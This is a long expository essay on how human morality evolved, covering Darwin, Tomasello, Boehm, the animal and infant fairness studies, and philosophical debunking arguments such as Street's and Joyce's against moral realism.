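Memory, combined with these instincts, produces remorse. Hunger is powerful, but it passes quickly and is hard to recall afterwards, whereas the social instincts are always present. A man who snatches his neighbour's food is soon full, but he still wants his neighbour's company and good opinion. When he looks back, the hunger seems trivial and he wishes he had resisted it. Once people have language, they can also tell each other how to behave, and habit makes it easier to obey.

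Darwin's best example is a swallow that migrates while her last chicks are still in the nest. The urge to fly south is stronger than her care for them, so she leaves and they die. Darwin thought that if she had a human memory, she would be unable to stop picturing the chicks dying of cold and hunger once she had arrived and the urge had passed.

The persistence of the social instincts explains regret better than it explains a sense of right and wrong. Darwin admitted in a note that hatred may be the most persistent feeling. A man who spared an enemy might therefore regret it for years, and by Darwin's test his regret would look like a guilty conscience. Darwin could answer that sympathy and public opinion distinguish such regret from guilt, but then they explain more of conscience than the persistence of the instincts does.

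Darwin thought that intelligent social animals could develop different moralities. If people grew up in the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would consider it their sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned his theory for undermining social order, and the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for treating the bees' brutality as moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. If Sidgwick was right, reasoning might lead a species away from its instincts.

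Much of Darwin's evidence about animals came from other people's stories. In one, an old male baboon went back through a pack of dogs to rescue a young baboon. In another, a traveller who found a very fat blind pelican concluded that other pelicans had been feeding it. Darwin also reported that some animals drive out a wounded companion or gore it to death, which he called almost the blackest fact in natural history.

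In a later chapter of *The Descent of Man*, Darwin recognised that helping each other could help a tribe win its wars but leave its bravest men with fewer children than its cowards. He suggested that people began to help others because they learned that they would usually get help in return, and that the love of praise and the fear of blame were even stronger motives. Most current theories develop one of these two suggestions.

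### Huxley against Kropotkin

Huxley and the Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin both accepted Darwin's theory but drew opposite lessons from it. In an 1888 essay, Huxley compared the animal world to a gladiators' show and described early human life outside the family as Hobbes's war of all against all. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he concluded that moral progress depends on fighting this process, not imitating it. He later compared society to a garden. The gardener is as much a part of nature as the weeds, but the plants he wants survive only if he keeps pulling the weeds.

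In *Ethics and Evolution*, Avery (2017) remembers Huxley for emphasising ruthless competition. Huxley did see nature that way, but he wanted society to restrain that competition and accepted that human sympathy had also evolved.

Kropotkin spent several years in Siberia in the 1860s, where he looked for a bitter struggle between animals of the same species and mostly failed to find one. He saw animals struggling against blizzards and frost, and thousands of deer gathering to cross the river Amur ahead of deep snow. He later answered Huxley in a series of articles that became the book *Mutual Aid* (1902). In his view, the animals that help each other are usually the fittest, and human morality continues habits much older than humanity.

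Huxley and Kropotkin were partly talking about different things. If a blizzard kills half a herd, the deer with thicker coats will leave more offspring, so the deer are competing in Darwin's sense even if they never fight. Kropotkin tended to explain helping by its benefit to the species, but that doesn't explain why a deer that lets the others break the trail through the snow wouldn't do best. Huxley had the opposite problem. If selection is like a gladiators' show, it's unclear how it produced people who want to stop the fighting.

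### Partners who need each other

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks moral faculties evolved because early humans could no longer feed themselves alone. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he dates the first of two steps to roughly 400,000 years ago, when food that individuals could get by themselves had become scarce and people had to hunt and gather with a partner.

A simple game shows how this differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two hunters, Ann and Bob, can catch a stag together and get 3 points each. Either can catch a hare alone for 1 point, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If Ann expects Bob to hunt the stag, she does better by joining him than by catching a hare, so she has no temptation to defect. She should hunt the stag whenever the chance that Bob turns up is more than one in three.

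The hunters still have to divide the meat. If Bob takes 5 of the 6 points, he gets 2 more than an equal share that day. But if nobody will hunt with him again, he gets 1 point a day from hares instead of 3, and after two days he is behind. Selection would then favour hunters who cared about their partners, treated them as equals and felt they owed them a share. Tomasello thinks this produced a sense of obligation, but only between two partners while they worked together.

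The second step came within about the last 150,000 years, as groups grew and competed with each other. People now depended on a whole group, including many near-strangers, so they needed shared rules about how anyone should behave. On this account, "you owe me half" became "people should share", and members enforced the rule even when they were not the victims.

Tomasello's best evidence comes from children. In a 2011 experiment by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues, pairs of three-year-olds received unequal numbers of marbles. The luckier child evened out the numbers more often if the two had pulled ropes together to get the marbles than if they had worked separately or done no work. Chimpanzees in a similar test didn't share more after working together. These results fit the theory well, but adults had already spent three years telling the children to share. The theory's dates are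 much less certain, because fossils can't show when a sense of obligation arose.

### Coalitions against bullies

Chimpanzees have dominant males who take what they want, and the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably did too. But most mobile hunter-gatherers have no bosses and share the meat of large animals throughout the camp. To explain this difference, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed descriptions of dozens of small societies and concluded that people maintain this equality on purpose. He called the arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy because the weak unite to dominate the strong.

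Most of the methods are mild. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, a hunter who has killed a large animal can expect the others to complain about how thin it is, to keep him from becoming arrogant. If a man ignores gossip and ridicule, the group may shun him or drive him out. As a last resort, it may kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case in which a !Kung community together killed a man who had killed others.

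Coalitions and weapons make punishing a bully much safer. If there is a 20% chance that he will injure one of his attackers, a person who confronts him alone bears the whole risk, but ten people attacking together face a 2% risk each. In Boehm's view, men who couldn't control themselves therefore left fewer children, while those who could anticipate the group's anger did better. Conscience evolved to provide this early warning, which people feel as shame.

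A small disadvantage would be enough, since a 1% difference in offspring can make a common variant rare within about 15,000 years. But this would only happen if bullying was partly heritable and bullies left fewer children. Powerful men in many later societies had more wives and children than anyone else, so the effect could have reversed whenever the coalitions failed.

Boehm explains self-restraint better than he explains kindness. Fear of the group gives a man a reason not to steal meat, but no reason to sit up all night with a sick friend. In Tomasello's account, partners have a reason to care about each other, so the two accounts may each be right about a different part of morality.

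### Norms that spread by copying

Neither account explains well why people feel strongly about rules that have little to do with cooperation, such as what to eat or how to bury the dead. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and others think much of the explanation is cultural. People copy the majority and successful people, so rules can spread and change much faster than genes.

Once punishment is common, it can keep almost any rule in place. Suppose that in a group of ten, a member loses 2 points by obeying a rule, and each of the other nine takes half a point from anyone who breaks it. A rule-breaker saves 2 points but loses 4.5. The calculation is the same whether the rule is to share meat or to wear a particular hat. Boyd and Richerson made this argument in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

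Someone still has to punish rule-breakers, which takes effort and can be dangerous. But when nearly everyone obeys, punishment is rarely needed, so those willing to do it lose very little. Even a weak tendency to copy the majority can then keep them willing. Groups with different rules may compete, and those whose rules help them cooperate may grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Selection between groups works better on these cultural rules than on genes, because migrants usually adopt local rules but keep their own genes.

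Over a long period, living in groups that punish rule-breakers would change people genetically, because those who learn rules quickly and feel bad about breaking them have an advantage. Culture may thus have created the conditions in which guilt and shame evolved.

Evidence for the cultural part comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In 2001, Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 small societies. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who depend little on people outside their families, and 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews. Average offers were higher in societies that traded more and depended more on cooperation. Such differences would be very hard to explain genetically. Still, even the Machiguenga offered much more than the smallest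 possible amount, so the variation has limits.

### Do all societies value cooperation?

If morality evolved to support cooperation, people everywhere should approve of cooperative behaviour. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues tested this in 2019 with anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from around the world. They looked for seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives,
- helping one's group,
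- returning favours,
- being brave,
- deferring to superiors,
- dividing disputed resources fairly, and
- respecting other people's property.

"Is It Good to Cooperate?", a 2019 study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, looked at seven kinds of cooperative behavior, including helping family and respecting others' property. It found 962 passages in which people judged one of these behaviors to be good or bad, and in 961 of them they judged it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in the Pacific, where stealing openly could earn a man admiration because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

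In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to extend the study to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They counted words connected with each of the seven kinds of behaviour and again found evidence of most of these behaviours in most societies, in every region.

The agreement is impressive, and it counts against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. But it doesn't establish that morality is only about cooperation, because the researchers searched for cooperative behaviour and then asked whether people approved of it. A study of rules about food, sex or burial might have found just as many moral judgements, with much less agreement. The second study is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a word count can't distinguish a passage that praises loyalty to brothers from one that describes a quarrel with them.

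Agreement also doesn't show that the values are innate. People everywhere cook, but cooking could have spread because it is useful. Every society has to raise children, settle disputes and defend itself, so people might have worked out similar rules many times. The results support the view that cooperation shaped morality, but they don't show how much of the shaping was genetic.

### Capuchins, cucumbers and grapes

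Other animals could help separate genes from culture, because a sense of fairness in monkeys would be hard to attribute to human teaching. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys seemed to have one. A monkey handed over a token and got a piece of cucumber. When the monkey next to it got a grape for a token, the first monkey often refused to continue, and sometimes threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

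The monkey might have resented the other monkey getting a better reward, or might have lost interest in cucumber after seeing a grape. To separate these explanations, experimenters can put the grape in an empty cage, or show it to both animals and then give both cucumber. If monkeys care about fairness, they should refuse cucumber more often when another monkey gets the grape.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 302 animals of 18 species and more than 60,000 observations. The odds of a refusal were about 29% higher when a partner got a better deal, but the uncertainty ranged from a 3% decrease to a 72% increase, so this could have been chance. When a better food was visible, whether or not a partner got it, the odds were about 67% higher, which was statistically significant.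 Among only the situations in which a better food was visible, giving it to a partner made no difference on average.

This is strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. In the last comparison, the range of uncertainty still allowed an increase of about 41% in the odds. The researchers obtained data from 23 of the 30 publications they asked about, and covered only tasks in which an animal accepts or refuses a reward. Animals could also care about unfairness from a companion but not from a human handing out food.

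Bonobos may be an exception. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo and found that they refused more often when a partner got a grape and they got apple or carrot. Both foods were in view in every trial, so seeing the grapes couldn't explain the difference. Refusals were rare, though, at 57 in 1,138 trials.

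The same team then repeated, with bonobos, a test that had undermined the case for fairness in chimpanzees. In the earlier test, chimpanzees refused food more often when a human gave it out than when a machine did, with or without a partner. They seemed disappointed in the human. Such disappointment didn't explain the bonobos' behaviour, but an aversion to inequality only partly fitted the results. The study tested six animals from one social group, too few to conclude much about bonobos in general.

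*Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025) notes that repeated experiments have confirmed that capuchins return favours by sharing food, whereas tests of their aversion to inequality have given variable results. A monkey can return a favour without comparing what everyone got, so reciprocity may have evolved long before a sense of fairness did.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

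Psychologists have also looked for morality in infants, who have had little time to learn it. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants were then offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Others soon suggested a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may like whatever they associate with bouncing. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) reports that changing such details easily shifted infants' preferences. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer.

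Hamlin and Karen Wynn later used a different show, in which a puppet tried to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to repeat this result, following the original method closely the first time, but did not confirm the preference.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), the largest test, repeated the hill show with 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The 37 participating laboratories, on five continents, followed the same plan. Among infants who saw the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what guessing would produce. When a lifeless object replaced the climber, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up, which also didn't differ from chance. If about half of the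 infants saw the climber, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points, so a preference as strong as the one reported in 2007 is very unlikely with this show.

But researchers have also tested infants without the hill. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, cite a review that combined many experiments, including failed replications, and still found an overall preference for helpers. In their own online experiments with 141 infants, eleven-month-olds looked longer at a puppet that always returned a dropped ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet behaved differently once in five times, the results were mixed or the preference disappeared. Looking longer at a puppet is weaker evidence of liking it than reaching for it is.

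Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, that preference might not be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) explores the possibility that infants take helping as a sign that two characters are close, not that the helper is good. The evidence from animals is also mixed. According to *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (2025), chimpanzees, orangutans and horses have preferred generous humans to selfish ones in some experiments, while cats showed no preference.

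The failed replication removes some of the best-known evidence for an inborn moral sense, but it doesn't show that morality is learned. Inherited traits can appear long after birth, as beards do. An evolved moral faculty could develop at three years as easily as at six months, although its effects would then be much harder to distinguish from those of teaching.

### Morality as a by-product of intelligence

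The biologist Francisco Ayala argued in 2010 that moral judgement is a by-product of three abilities that selection favoured because they helped people to make tools and plan. These are the abilities to foresee the consequences of one's actions, to judge some things better than others, and to choose between alternatives. In his view, moral judgement requires all three and followed once people had them. Someone who can foresee that opening a sluice will water his field can also foresee that it will flood his neighbour's, and can ask whether he should do it. Ayala thought that moral codes, unlike the capacity for judgement, come mostly from culture.

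Ayala's account partly agrees with Darwin's, because Darwin also thought that conscience appears once intelligence is high enough. But Darwin started from animals that already had sympathy and a need for company. Evidence from people with psychopathic traits suggests that he was right to include feelings. Many of them have normal intelligence and can say what the rules are, yet they feel little guilt about breaking them. Ayala could reply that such people do make moral judgements but don't care about them. His account would then plausibly explain moral judgement, but not sympathy or guilt.

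A by-product can also become useful later. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and selection then reshaped the feathers for flight. Moral judgement may have begun as a side effect of planning and then changed because groups punished people who judged badly. It's very hard to tell now whether this happened.

### Testing stories about the past

Critics of evolutionary explanations of behaviour often call them "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould complained in 1979 that biologists who had to give up one story about a trait's usefulness replaced it with another. Explanations of morality are especially open to this objection because a story can be found for opposite traits. Generosity can be explained by partners preferring generous people, and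 selfishness by selfish people leaving more children.

The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that children who grow up together lose any later sexual interest in each other, and that moral disapproval of incest comes from this. If he was right, people who lived longer with a brother or sister should disapprove more strongly of incest between other people, which a purely cultural rule against incest wouldn't predict. In 2003 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found that those who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex did disapprove more, even when the sibling was not a genetic relative. People's beliefs about how closely they were related to the sibling made no further difference.

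The larger theories are harder to test in this way. Tomasello and Boehm both expect people to feel shame, share meat and dislike cheats, so evidence that people do these things doesn't help us choose between their theories. Hamann's marble experiment is better evidence, because only Tomasello's theory specifically predicts that working together increases sharing.

### Kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders

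Darwin thought that animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community, and that tribes whose members helped one another succeeded by defeating other tribes. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles used a computer model to ask whether generosity and hostility could have evolved together.

People in their model could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile ("parochial") towards others. Altruists gave something up to help their group. Tolerant people gained by trading with outsiders, which hostile people couldn't do. So within a group, someone who was altruistic, hostile or both did worse than someone who was neither. But when groups fought, only people who were both altruistic and hostile took part, because fighting was dangerous and the whole group shared the gains. Groups with more of these fighters tended to win and to replace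 the losers.

In the simulations, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders did well by itself, but the two could spread together. Altruists who weren't hostile didn't fight, and selfish people who were hostile left the fighting to others. The simulated populations were usually either warlike, with many hostile altruists, or peaceful, with many tolerant but selfish people.

The model describes only a possible history, which depends on how often early groups fought and how completely the winners replaced the losers. Bowles later estimated from burial sites and records of hunter-gatherers that war caused around 14% of adult deaths, but other researchers dispute such figures, partly because burials with obvious wounds attract more attention. The model also leaves out many ways for kindness to evolve without war, such as through parental care or the cooperative hunting Tomasello describes.

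Choi and Bowles's model shows that explaining altruism doesn't necessarily explain kindness to everyone. Darwin hoped that reason would extend sympathy from the tribe to the nation, and then to people of all nations. If the model is right, that extension might have to overcome a hostility to outsiders that evolved along with the sympathy.

### What looks inherited and what looks learned

Sympathy has the best evidence of evolved roots, because kin selection predicts it and other mammals seem to have simple forms of it. In experiments that began in 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats learn to open a tube to free a trapped companion. The rats may only want company, but they helped strangers of their own strain and not those of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain and ignored those of their own. A rat apparently inherits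 the tendency to help but has to learn whom to help. Something similar may be true of people, which would explain why sympathy is universal but its limits vary so much.

The tendency to return favours probably has evolved roots too, given the models and the consistent results with capuchins. Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to avoid getting less than someone else. This objection to unfair treatment may have evolved in humans after they separated from other apes. Radovanović and colleagues note that objecting to getting more than someone else develops later in childhood, and not consistently across cultures, so it looks much more dependent on upbringing.

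People probably also evolved a readiness to learn and enforce norms. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello, an adult showed children a new game with simple rules. When a puppet played it wrongly, three-year-olds protested and tried to correct it, although the mistake harmed nobody. The rules could not have been innate, because the experimenters had made them up. Most rules about food, dress, property and marriage are probably not innate either, though the ban on incest between siblings is a likely exception.

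The evidence for guilt is thinner. Guilt seems to be widespread in humans, and both Boehm and the cultural theorists can explain why it would be useful, but there is no good test for it in animals. Darwin agreed that dogs have something very like a conscience, and many owners would say the same because their dogs look guilty after misbehaving. In a 2009 experiment, Alexandra Horowitz had owners tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room. She sometimes misled the owners about whether the dog had eaten it. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat.

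## Does an evolutionary origin support or undermine moral beliefs?

Most people believe parents owe special care to their own children. If a mother lets her son go hungry while she cooks for strangers, most would say she has done wrong, even if the strangers are hungry too. Kin selection explains fairly well why people believe this. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation makes the belief more credible, less credible or neither.

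### Spencer's morals from evolution

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought evolution could show people how to live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that evolution moves towards a greater "totality of life", meaning longer lives with richer thought, feeling and action. He thought the most evolved conduct was that of permanently peaceful societies, whose members help each other and raise their families without hindering others, though he is often remembered as a defender of ruthless competition. In Spencer's view, parents should care for their children because this serves the goal of evolution.

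Selection has no goal, however. Tapeworms descend from animals that had guts, and losing the gut was as much a product of selection as the human brain was. Selection also favours infanticide in lions. Males that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. If human stepfathers had inherited the same tendency, it would still be wrong for them to act on it. So the fact that selection favoured parental care can't be what makes it right.

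### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality describe what is the case and then start saying what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. Suppose someone argues that children die without years of care, that their parents are best placed to provide it, and that parents therefore ought to provide it. A person could accept both facts and reject the conclusion without contradiction. The argument needs another premise, such as "whoever is best placed to give children what they need ought to do so." But that premise is itself a claim about what ought to be, and evolution doesn't establish it.

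Hume's gap therefore means that, apart from trivial exceptions, we can't deduce what people ought to do from facts alone. Facts still matter, because people who share a moral premise can often settle an argument by checking them. The gap also doesn't show that there are no moral truths.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Spencer and others who tried to define goodness in natural terms. If "good" meant "helps people survive", asking whether it is good to help people survive would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But people who wonder whether it would be good to keep a dying man alive for another painful month are not confused about what the words mean. Moore thought that the same kind of question stays open for any natural property, and concluded that goodness can't be one.

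Moore's open question is a good objection to definitions that should be obvious to anyone who understands the words. It is weaker against identities that people have to discover. Water is H2O, but for centuries people who understood the word "water" could still wonder what water was made of. Some philosophers think that goodness is likewise identical to a natural property, and Moore's question doesn't refute their view.

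Both objections concern attempts to support moral claims with facts about nature. Such facts could still undermine a moral belief by showing that people would have held it whether or not it was true.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used evolution to argue against moral realism. She counts a view as realist only if it makes some claims about value true independently even of the attitudes we would have after careful reflection. Her argument has five steps:

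1. Selection has strongly influenced what people value, and so which moral judgements they make.
2. If this influence has no connection with independent moral truths, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for most of those judgements to be true.
3. If there is a connection, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths.
4. A better scientific explanation of the same judgements doesn't mention moral truths at all.
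5. Realists must therefore accept either that most moral judgements are probably false or a poor scientific explanation. Neither is acceptable, so realism is false.

Street thinks people inherit a simple pull towards caring for their children, like the one a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than inheriting the belief that parents owe their children special care. Language and reflection then build on that pull. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and their moral codes would probably have reflected this.

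She compares the coincidence in step 2 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but there would be no reason to expect it to.

Steps 3 and 4 compare two explanations of parental care. On what Street calls the tracking account, ancestors who recognised that they owed their children care left more descendants because they had recognised a truth. On her own account, parents fed their children because they felt the children needed feeding, and children who were fed were more likely to survive. This would have happened whether or not the parents owed them anything. Her explanation is simpler, and it also covers judgements that many people now reject. Favouring one's own group over outsiders may have helped our ancestors reproduce, but few realists would say that people have this tendency because outsiders really matter less.

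In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. The philosopher David Copp makes tracking more plausible by tying moral truths to what societies need. He thinks a moral code is correct if it helps a society to survive, cooperate and live in peace. A society that neglected its children wouldn't last, so evolved beliefs about parental care would be roughly true. Street replied that Copp finds his theory plausible because he has the same evolved intuitions as everyone else. Copp's theory may also justify beliefs about parental care in the wrong way. If a society could raise its children just as well in public nurseries, it's unclear why, on his theory, parents would still owe their own children anything special.

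Street thinks that many of our moral judgements are true and that realism can't explain how this could be. She doesn't conclude, for example, that parents owe their children nothing.

### Joyce's argument

Richard Joyce uses similar facts to argue that moral beliefs themselves are unjustified. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), he went further and claimed that selection gave people a tendency to see "values that it does not contain" in the world. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) he concluded only that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs, which might still be true. The later argument runs roughly as follows:

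1. Evolution, psychology and culture can fully explain why people make moral judgements.
2. This explanation doesn't require any of those judgements to be true.
3. There is no independent evidence that they are true.
4. A belief is unjustified if its full explanation doesn't require its truth and there is no independent evidence for it.
5. Moral beliefs are therefore unjustified.

Joyce imagines a man who discovers that he believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because somebody gave him a pill that causes this belief. Napoleon did lose, but the man should suspend judgement until he checks. By the same reasoning, a mother who learns that evolution led her to believe she owes her son special care should stop being sure that she does. She would presumably still love and feed him, as other mammals feed their young without beliefs about duty.

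The man can look up Waterloo in a history book, but it's much less clear how the mother could check her belief. Joyce can say that this makes the mother's position worse than the man's. Realists can answer that she checks her belief by thinking about her reasons, for example that her son is helpless and depends on her, and that she chose to have him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Joyce's first premise in this way. People who think human trafficking is wrong can point to the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If they believe it is wrong because these features make it wrong, evolution and culture don't fully explain the belief. Neither Joyce nor a realist can assume at the start an answer to whether people ever recognise moral truths.

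This reply is more convincing about trafficking than about parental care. Birds and rats look after their young without thinking about reasons, so people would probably favour their own children even if they had never found a good argument for it, and the arguments they do give may be rationalisations.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary claims made by Street and Joyce are plausible. The doubt is reasonable for many moral beliefs, since the evidence that guilt or a sense of fairness evolved is mixed. But the evidence for evolved sympathy for relatives is some of the best, so parental care is about the strongest example Street and Joyce could choose. Even so, an evolved origin might not settle how people should use the moral sense now. *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011) argues against Joyce that developed moralities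 can give the moral sense new roles. Pianists, for example, have good reasons for where they put their fingers, even though fingers evolved long before pianos.

### If survival is good

David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg accept, at least for the sake of argument, that moral truths had no influence on human evolution, but they deny that this makes true moral beliefs a coincidence. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both. Similarly, some third factor might explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths.

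For Enoch, this factor is that survival is good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, so if survival is good, those beliefs will often be right about what is good. The belief that parents owe their children care keeps children alive, which is good, so the belief is at least roughly correct.

Wielenberg uses the example of rights. He suggests that a creature has rights if it has certain mental abilities, and that it also needs these abilities to believe it has rights. Any creature that believes it has rights would therefore be correct, whatever caused the belief.

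Selection favours whatever spreads genes, which can include killing cubs, so the appeal to "survival" in Enoch's explanation is a problem. The explanation also doesn't fully support the belief that parents have a special duty to their own children. If it is good for children to survive, then somebody should feed them, but it doesn't follow that a mother owes more to her son than to an equally hungry boy next door. Enoch could add that children do best when particular adults are responsible for them. The special duty would then be only a useful division of labour, and many parents think it is more than that.

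A more general objection is that selection would have led people to think survival is good even if it weren't, so Enoch relies on one evolved belief to defend the others. Realists can reply that scientists also use their eyes to study whether eyes are reliable. That's true, but such tests can reveal mistakes. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and an astronomer who predicts an eclipse on the wrong day will find out. It's hard to think of anything that would similarly show people they were wrong to think survival is good.

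Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering whether pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. If so, selection pushed people towards a moral truth by making them value pleasure and avoid pain. If not, people's moral beliefs probably are badly mistaken, and realists should say so. Evolution does not add to the doubts that people could already have had about morality in either case.

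Skarsaune's argument shows that evolution doesn't refute realism, but it can still weaken the evidence for particular moral beliefs. Before Darwin, someone might have argued that we probably have special duties to our children because people in nearly every society believe we do. If they all inherited a tendency to believe this, their agreement is weaker evidence, just as ten witnesses are less convincing if they all got the story from one newspaper.

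Street also denies that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. Suppose pain is only a sensation, and a drug makes a patient enjoy it. It seems odd to insist the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. If instead disliking the sensation is part of what makes it pain, its badness depends on an attitude. Some realists can accept this. They think pain is bad because of how it feels to the person who has it, and would be bad even if he judged that it wasn't.

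### Perception, mathematics and reasons for belief

If evolution undermines moral beliefs, it might undermine everything else people believe, as Plantinga argued. Street answers that biologists can't explain ordinary perception without mentioning the things people perceive. Ancestors who noticed fires did better because there were fires that could burn them. To explain why parents feed their children, a biologist has to mention hungry children and food, but need not mention a duty to feed them.

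Joyce draws the same contrast with mathematics, as Adams (2007) reports in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*. If two lions enter a cave and one comes out, a man who thinks two minus one is zero will walk in and get eaten. Believing that two minus one is one apparently helps because the belief is true.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has argued that the man's death can also be explained without numbers. A lion went into the cave, a different lion went in, and only one of them has come out, so a lion is still inside. If there are also independent facts about numbers, they seem to add no more to this explanation than moral facts add to the explanation of parental care. So either evolution also undermines realism about mathematics, or a belief can be justified even though the facts it describes had no role in its evolution.

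Moral beliefs still differ from arithmetical ones. It's hard to imagine a successful animal that consistently miscounts lions, but many successful animals kill or abandon their young. Darwin's hive bees would have had very different moral beliefs from ours, though presumably the same arithmetic. The variety of possible moralities may therefore be a better reason to doubt our moral beliefs than the fact that selection didn't favor beliefs for being true. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects the most prominent arguments, which rely on the lack of selection for true moral beliefs, but argues that another kind of evolutionary argument can succeed.

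Reasons for belief are a harder case for Street. Smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, and selection presumably influenced our tendency to think so. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common objection, that if her argument works against realism about reasons for action, it also works against realism about reasons for belief. What counts as evidence would then depend on people's attitudes, which seems absurd. Street accepts, in a note, that her argument can probably be extended to reasons for belief. If so, her own evidence against realism is a reason to reject it only for people whose attitudes make it one. She isn't contradicting herself, because most of her readers do care about evidence, but many of them will find realism easier to believe than this view of evidence.

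### Can reasoning correct evolved intuitions?

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks people can use reason to go beyond the moral feelings they inherited. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who gets on may end up further along than he intended. For example, a man who wants a share of the meat from a hunt has to give the others a reason they can accept, so he says that everyone who hunted should get a share. That rule also applies when he would prefer to keep the meat. If people keep asking why such rules should stop at their own group, they may find no good answer and extend the rules to foreigners, and then to animals.

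In a 2012 paper, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer used this idea against Street to defend the principle that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. Selection would hardly have favoured people who believed this, since they would have helped strangers even when this left their own children worse off. Evolution therefore gives us a reason to doubt that parents owe their own children more, but not to doubt the principle itself. Singer can still recommend that parents put their children first in everyday life, because children usually do best with parents who love them. He would recommend this only as a rule that produces good results, so he would make exceptions when the money parents spend on their children could do far more good elsewhere.

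Singer has also used research by the psychologist Joshua Greene on two well-known cases. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but would not push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person and save five. Thinking about pushing the man produces more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than thinking about diverting the trolley, and Greene attributes the difference to an evolved alarm at hands-on violence. He thinks people should trust this alarm less than they trust calculations about saving lives.

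One way to test this is to remove the hands-on violence. In a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, about 31% of people approved of pushing the man, while about 63% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Touching him matters a great deal to people's judgements, though it's hard to defend as morally important. But more than a third still objected to the switch, and they may have had a good reason, such as believing that nobody should use a man's body to stop a trolley.

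Street replies to Singer that people can only assess moral judgements by using other moral judgements. If selection distorted them all, reflection is like cleaning dirty equipment with a dirty cloth. Singer's principle is that everyone's good counts equally, but this leaves open what is good. He therefore needs a further belief, such as that suffering is bad, and selection gave people a strong tendency to believe this, at least about their own suffering. If he can trust that belief despite its origin, it's not obvious why parents can't trust theirs.

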